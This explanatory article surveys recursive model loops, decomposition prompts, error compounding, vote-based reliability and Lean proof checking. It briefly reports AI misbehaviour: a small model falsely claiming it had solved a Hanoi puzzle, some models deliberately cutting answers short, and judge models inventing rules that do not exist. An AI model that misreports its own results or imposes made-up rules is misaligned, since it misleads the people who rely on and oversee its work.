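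Zhang and colleagues chose tasks in which the work grows at different rates as the input gets longer. In S-NIAH, the model has to find one phrase planted in unrelated text, so the amount of relevant material stays the same as the text grows. In OOLONG, the prompt is a long list of general-knowledge questions, and the model has to say, for example, whether more of them ask for a number than for a definition. The list does not label the questions by category, so the model has to classify each one. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to list all pairs of users whose questions meet some condition, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users.

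The S-NIAH results are published only as a curve, over lengths from about 8,000 to a million tokens. Plain GPT-5 did well on this task as the text grew, until the input no longer fit in its context window. The table gives scores for the other tasks and for two more: multiple-choice questions about large collections of code, and questions like the one about the stew, asked over 1,000 documents.

| System with GPT-5 | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
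|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarise when the window is full | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Prompt as a variable, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt as a variable, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Prompt as a variable, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

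On the 1,000 documents, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the input did not fit. For these very long inputs, the gain came from storing the text outside the model, and recursion contributed little. Without the extra calls, the new system scored only about three points lower. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that can search files, did slightly better than the new system.

Recursion mattered more on OOLONG, where no keyword reveals what kind of answer a question requires. The system scored 56.0 with recursive calls and 36.0 without them, compared with 44.0 for GPT-5 alone. The 12-point lead over GPT-5 amounts to about six of the 50 tasks, so it could easily be chance.

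The F1 score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 0.1 to 58.0, a jump too big for chance even with only 20 tasks. F1 combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed. The input was far smaller than GPT-5's window, and a run with a different model, Qwen3-Coder, suggests that the difficulty was writing out the answer. In that run, the code sent 787 questions to further model calls in batches of 100, collected the categories, and found 131 users who met the condition. Two nested loops in Python then wrote out all 8,515 pairs of those users. A model on its own would have to write that list token by token without losing its place. Here the model labelled a list that grows in proportion to the input, and Python wrote the list of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of matching users.

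The summarising agent in the table's second row is a weak baseline on this task. An input of 32,000 tokens does not fill its 272,000-token window, so it may never have had to summarise, and its scores on the last two tasks are almost the same as those of plain GPT-5. The comparison therefore does not test the theorem that one level of recursion adds nothing to good summarising. That theorem also leaves out persistent variables, which this system relies on.

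In the run with Qwen3-Coder, the nested loops stored the complete list in a variable. The model tried to return it, but the software did not accept the way it had marked its final answer. The model then rebuilt the list several times and eventually typed out a wrong answer itself. The run cost $1.12. Qwen3-Coder also made far more syntax errors than GPT-5, and Zhang and colleagues blame these for its lower average scores when calls could make further calls. On OOLONG, its score fell from 48 with one level of calls to 26 with two.

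The typical run cost less than a plain GPT-5 call, but a few very long runs made the average cost higher, at $0.43 against $0.14 on OOLONG.

### Do decomposition prompts still help?

Least-to-most prompting produced large gains in 2022 with models that did not plan unless a prompt showed them how. Companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models split problems up without instructions. In one direct test, Zhang and colleagues examined whether telling GPT-5.2 how to split problems up still helps.

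The experiment used LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems whose parts depend on one another. The hints in the experiment amount to a detailed, modern form of least-to-most prompting. The model should first use a separate call to list the subproblems and their dependencies, without solving any. It should then solve them in order, giving each call only the subproblem and the earlier answers it needs, and check every answer before using it. When GPT-5.2 worked alone, the hints left out the instructions about calls.

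| Problems solved | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | Python loop | Python loop, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 37.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 30.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 28.6% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Without a loop, the hints lowered the overall score by ten points. They helped only in mathematics, where GPT-5.2 with hints did better than any other setup, including the loop with the same kind of advice. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses outside mathematics to confusion, because the model had to follow a long procedure inside one context with nothing to keep the subproblems apart.

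In the loop, the same hints added 15 points. Most of the gain came in mathematics and computer science, where the loop without hints had done worse than the plain model. The hints may have helped there because they repeatedly tell the model to stop writing Python that searches for the solution and to pass the reasoning on to another call. Chess and logic puzzles probably suit a search program better, which would explain why the loop was already strong there.

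In this test, a decomposition prompt helped when software carried out the decomposition, but mostly hurt when the model had to do everything in one response. The test covered only one model on one benchmark, and the researchers wrote the hints for problems with exactly this structure, so such hints would probably help less on an unfamiliar problem. In a separate test on OOLONG, adding worked examples of other runs to the instructions improved both GPT-5's first attempt at splitting the task and its final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

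### Training a model to make the calls

A model can be trained to use the loop instead of having it explained in a prompt. Yang and colleagues did this in two experiments that accompany their theorems about recursive models. Their loop consists only of calls to fresh copies of the model, with no Python.

The first experiment used SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. In one example, five scientists decide whether to join a project, under conditions such as "either Alice joins or Carol joins". The model picks one scientist, Alice, supposes that she joins, and calls a copy of itself with that assumption. If the copy finds a contradiction, it returns "No", and the model then supposes that Alice doesn't join. In this example both choices fail, so no arrangement works.

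The researchers generated such searches with a standard backtracking algorithm and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to reproduce them. They trained it only on problems with up to 30 conditions, then tested it on 100 problems at each of three levels.

| Correct answers | Easy (4–19 conditions) | Medium (20–30) | Hard (31–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion weights | 98% | 95% | 64% |
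| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the hard problems, the larger models did no better than chance, while the small recursive model got 64% right although it had never seen a problem that long. But the models differed in training as well as in recursion. The recursive model had learned a correct algorithm for this one kind of puzzle, while the others received an ordinary prompt. The researchers also took the other models' scores from an earlier paper. Isolating the effect of recursion would require training the same small model on the same searches written out in a single context, and the SAT experiment has no such control.

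SAT cannot distinguish the power of recursion from that of summarising in principle. A machine can try the possible assignments one after another, storing only one at a time, so SAT is in PSPACE and a loop that summarises can solve it with a polynomial-size window.

The second experiment includes the missing control. The task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. Yang and colleagues trained three small networks, each with 3.18 million weights, on the same positions and proofs. One read each proof as a single long chain of thought, another used PENCIL, which erases finished reasoning within one context, and the third was a recursive model. The researchers then tested all three on new positions, some with proofs of the usual length and some with much longer ones.

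| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof correct, usual length | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole proof correct, longer proofs | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner named, usual length | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner named with a valid proof, usual length | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

All three networks named the right winner almost every time, because there are only two possible labels and the board is small. A network can use features of a position that correlate with winning, or make a mistake in the proof and still end on the right label. When every move and intermediate result also had to be legal and consistent, chain of thought lost 15 points and the recursive model only about 2.

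The "whole proof" rows count a proof as wrong if any token is wrong. The longer proofs averaged about 7,000 tokens as a chain of thought and 9,900 in recursive form. If errors are spread evenly, chain of thought made roughly one error in 1,500 tokens and the recursive model one in 10,000. But the test checks each next token given the correct text before it, so an early mistake never affects later predictions. The 38.5% therefore does not show that the network could finish such a long search by itself. The researchers let the networks generate proofs on their own only at the usual length.

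The researchers chose Go because, when generalized to boards of any size, it is one of the hardest problems in EXPTIME. But a 4 × 4 board allows at most about 43 million arrangements of stones, so a lookup table could hold every answer.

### Why a narrower view helps on longer problems

In Go, the recursive model's lead was modest on familiar lengths and very large on longer ones. Yang, Srebro, Li and David McAllester examined this pattern in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026). They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In this example, double(2) gives 4, squaring gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network read the full record of the calculation, and the other read only the subproblem it was working on.

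When test problems resembled the training problems, showing the network only the part of the record for the current subproblem helped little. That network reached high accuracy with fewer examples, but the one that read the whole record caught up once it had enough. The researchers explain this with a proof that a transformer reading the whole record needs only a constant number of extra layers to ignore everything outside the current subproblem. It therefore needs at most a constant factor more data to learn the right rule.

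On longer problems the two networks parted quickly. No training record had more than 595 tokens.

| Length of the record | Whole record visible | Only the subproblem visible |
|---|---|---|
| Half to all of the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Up to 1.25 times the limit | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

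The left-hand figures fall to about 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing one digit out of ten. The network could have represented the right rule but did not learn it in training. A long record contains many patterns that happen to go with the right answer in the training problems, and training tends to produce the simplest rule that fits them, even if that rule works for the wrong reason.

To check this explanation, the researchers planted such patterns in the training problems. In one set, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. Both networks solved new problems of this kind perfectly. When the planted value no longer matched the answer, the accuracy of the network given the full context fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases. The network given a narrower context still got 87.3% right, because that context had never included the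 planted value, so it could not have learned to copy it. Five other planted patterns had similar effects.

The planted patterns prove that the mechanism exists, but they don't show how often ordinary training data contains such traps. The guarantee for the narrower view covers only subproblems that the network has already seen, in whatever larger problem they appear, and not new kinds of subproblem. Still, the result fits the last-letter tests of 2022, where the loop mainly kept each step from getting harder as the list grew. In those tests, the model had not been trained for the loop, and the prompt still contained the earlier answers.

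### What has moved into training, and what has not

In 2022 a prompt had to bring out written intermediate steps, whereas models such as o3 and GPT-5 learn in training to reason before they answer. Models are now starting to learn in training when and how to split a problem, too. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on about 1,000 successful runs in which Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion, had worked with the Python loop. On the four tasks in the table above, which were unrelated to the training tasks, Qwen3-8B's scores in the loop rose by a median of 28%, and its runs became more than three times as fast. They trained it only to write the controlling code, reasoning that the calls themselves are ordinary requests that any decent model can answer.

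Before training, a script had to correct errors in the training data. The large model had misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of its turns and the command for returning a variable in 13%. The same sort of mistake ruined the run with 8,515 pairs. These are errors in using the interface between model and software, which a model can learn like any other convention. Until it does, the developers have to explain the interface in the prompt and adjust the prompt for each model. For example, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for simple tasks when given the prompt written for GPT-5, and the developers had to add a warning.

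Training can't replace external storage. In the Go experiment, the recursive model read at most 54 tokens at once, compared with 595 for PENCIL and 16,356 for chain of thought. It can follow a proof thousands of tokens long only because a program outside the network stores the rest.

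## Do long chains of calls stay correct?

A loop that keeps its state outside the model can run for millions of calls, but in many tasks one wrong answer makes the final result wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of s steps succeeds with probability p^s, as with the joins in the last-letter task. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries.

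Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how many steps a task can have before a model is more likely to fail than to succeed. The limit is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step, which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore do tasks ten times as long, although a test of single steps would barely show the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99%.

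### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that a mistake does not change the error rate of later steps. But a feedback loop puts mistakes into later prompts, so later steps build on the wrong value. In the last-letter task, for example, an extra letter in one answer stayed in every answer after it. A mistake can also make the model more likely to get the next step wrong.

Sinha and colleagues measured this second effect with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which implies at least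 one mistake every 22 turns or so.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a set containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. When none of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy was a little lower than at the start because the text had grown long. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, and using a larger model did not help.

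The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that after many mistakes the likely continuation is another mistake. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect. In September 2025, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of this task in a single response, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432.

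### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

Three months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, had started a public argument about such failures. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made larger step by step. The best known is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

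The models had to write out the whole list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time and began to fail at eight. Beyond some size, every model's accuracy dropped to zero. Putting the solution algorithm into the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps even when the prompt supplies the steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the failures on the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than Claude's limit of 64,000. Some models also deliberately stopped early to keep the answer short. The larger versions of another puzzle, about getting pairs of people across a river, had no solution. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints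 the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always got it right, though the number of trials was small.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable crossings and the largest towers but kept their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. In his revised reply, Lawsen also accepts that most models collapsed well below the limit. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not those with eight disks.

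Sinha and colleagues attribute the same results to failures of execution. They argue that the models knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before slipping. This is plausible, but the error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. If the rate were constant and the first mistake typically came at move 40, it would be about 1.7% per move. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it.

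A run printed in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows such a failure. The small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It wrote 40 more invalid moves, then incorrectly reported that all the disks had reached the target peg. It had written 63 moves, and the puzzle needs at least 127.

### A million steps without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers, in a loop that handles one move at a time:

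1. The controller sends a prompt with the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The controller discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
4. It collects answers until one of them has three more votes than any other, and puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

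Each prompt contains only the current position and the previous move, so it does not grow, and the model has no long record of earlier mistakes to imitate. Unlike in the Apple tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks rose. It was around one in 1,000 for responses of normal length. At that rate, without voting, the model would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time, but its chance of completing 20 disks would be about 1 in 10^456.

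To see how voting changes this, suppose that there are only two candidate answers. The model gives the right one with probability p and the wrong one with probability 1 − p, and voting continues until one leads by k. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. Since this is true of every such pair, the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1−p))^k to 1, and the step fails with probability

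1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

With p = 0.99, the ratio p/(1−p) is 99, so each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead k | Average calls per move, p = 0.99 | Whole run correct, p = 0.99 | Whole run correct, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | practically never | practically never |
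| 2 | 2.04 | practically never | 35% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 99% | over 99.99% |

When each call is 99% accurate, voting with about one extra call per step turns a run that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds. The vote lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks do not need many more votes per step.

Voting on single moves is essential. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get the whole answer right only about once in 23,000 calls, so collecting several matching right answers would take too many calls to be practical.

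The run needed more than three million calls and produced no wrong moves. Meyerson and colleagues had first estimated the error rates and costs of several models from a sample of moves. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars cheaper for the full run, because voting can correct mistakes but doesn't lower the price of each call. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service was not reliable enough for millions of calls.

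Voting has also worked outside puzzles. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through a chain of 196 tool calls that depended on one another. One wrong bit would normally produce a completely different fingerprint. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by voting on its elementary operations.

### What voting needs

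Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and the same wrong answer otherwise. If the required lead is four votes, the right answer wins only 16% of the time, compared with 40% for a single call. Requiring a larger lead lowers the success rate further.

The calculation also assumes that every step has the same error rate and that mistakes are independent. If one of the million moves had p = 0.4, the run could succeed at most 16% of the time at a lead of four votes, however reliable the other moves were. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random moves, two runs had no mistakes in common. This was encouraging, but the sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent mistakes would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

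Discarding suspicious responses helped mainly with these shared mistakes. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, a hundred times the usual rate. Meyerson and colleagues first used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but discarding those answers instead left fewer moves on which both votes were wrong. Bad formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong earlier in the response.

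Voting depends on random sampling, because greedy decoding would produce the same vote every time for a given prompt. The universality proofs instead rely on deterministic output and a check of every prompt that can occur.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers supplied the decomposition. The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model only had to apply it. When the steps are not known in advance, as with the school mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, finding them may be the hard part. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with a version in which models also propose and vote on ways to split up large multiplications. Voting is also harder with open-ended text, because two correct answers rarely match word for word and something has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

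The experiment shows a large gain in reliability, but not in what the system can compute. The researchers acknowledge that a program of a few lines solves the Towers of Hanoi without a language model.

### Checking by the model and checking from outside

Voting compares a model's answers only with one another, so it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Another option is to ask the model to review and correct its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without outside feedback, the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning, and their answers sometimes got worse.

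The evidence since then is mixed. Reasoning models do revise their work, and the experiments on running totals suggest that their earlier mistakes affect them much less. On the hardest Apple puzzles, though, the models often settled on an early wrong solution and used the rest of their tokens on it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models as judges of other agents' steps. The judges overlooked small factual errors in long texts and subtle mistakes in tool calls. They also marked correct steps as wrong because they applied rules that did not exist.

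A check from outside the model avoids this problem because its result does not depend on the model's own judgment. It could be a compiler that rejects invalid code, a database that returns the actual figure, or a proof checker that tests each logical step. If the check never makes a mistake, the loop can repeat a step until the answer passes. A model that is right only 10% of the time then needs ten attempts per step on average, whereas voting at that accuracy would usually pick a wrong answer whenever the wrong answers agree. Repeating only the failed step also takes much less computation than discarding whole runs, as rejection sampling does.

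Outside checks differ in how much they cover. A compiler accepts any program that follows the rules of the language, even one that does the wrong thing, so developers also need to test what the program does. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. That is a demanding test, but it can miss bugs that Linux does not trigger.

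### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proof allows a much stricter check. People or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

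Without a checker, even if each of the 29,500 theorems independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in seven trillion. With Lean, a wrong proof fails to compile, so an agent can try again before other agents build on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, confirms that the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders.

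The checker ensures that each step is correct, but not that it helps complete the proof. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved and what they still needed to prove. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that stores this information outside the models as a graph linking each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. Work reused from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

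*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. In this run, 1,000 agents shared a database, in which they claimed tasks and left notes, and a repository where a grader checked every submitted proof. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and produced a proof a seventh as long. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas (intermediate results) from the earlier proof. The decomposition was therefore partly given, whereas in the Hanoi experiment it was entirely given.

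The largest case so far is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, says the agents worked from a blueprint that the team gave them at the start.

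Here the checker also caught mistakes in the source material. Most were typographical errors or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. According to *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's version proves it a different way. Comparing answers from several models trained on the same articles might well have missed the error.

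Checking can require a lot of computing power. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of memory when he tried to compile the first Fermat proof on his own machine, and needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes this and explains what a successful check does not establish.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk". Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

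The mismatch can also be in scope. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it published in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic checked for a mismatch by running another program, which confirmed that the statement its agents had proved matches the one in Mathlib, the library that Lean's users maintain and review.
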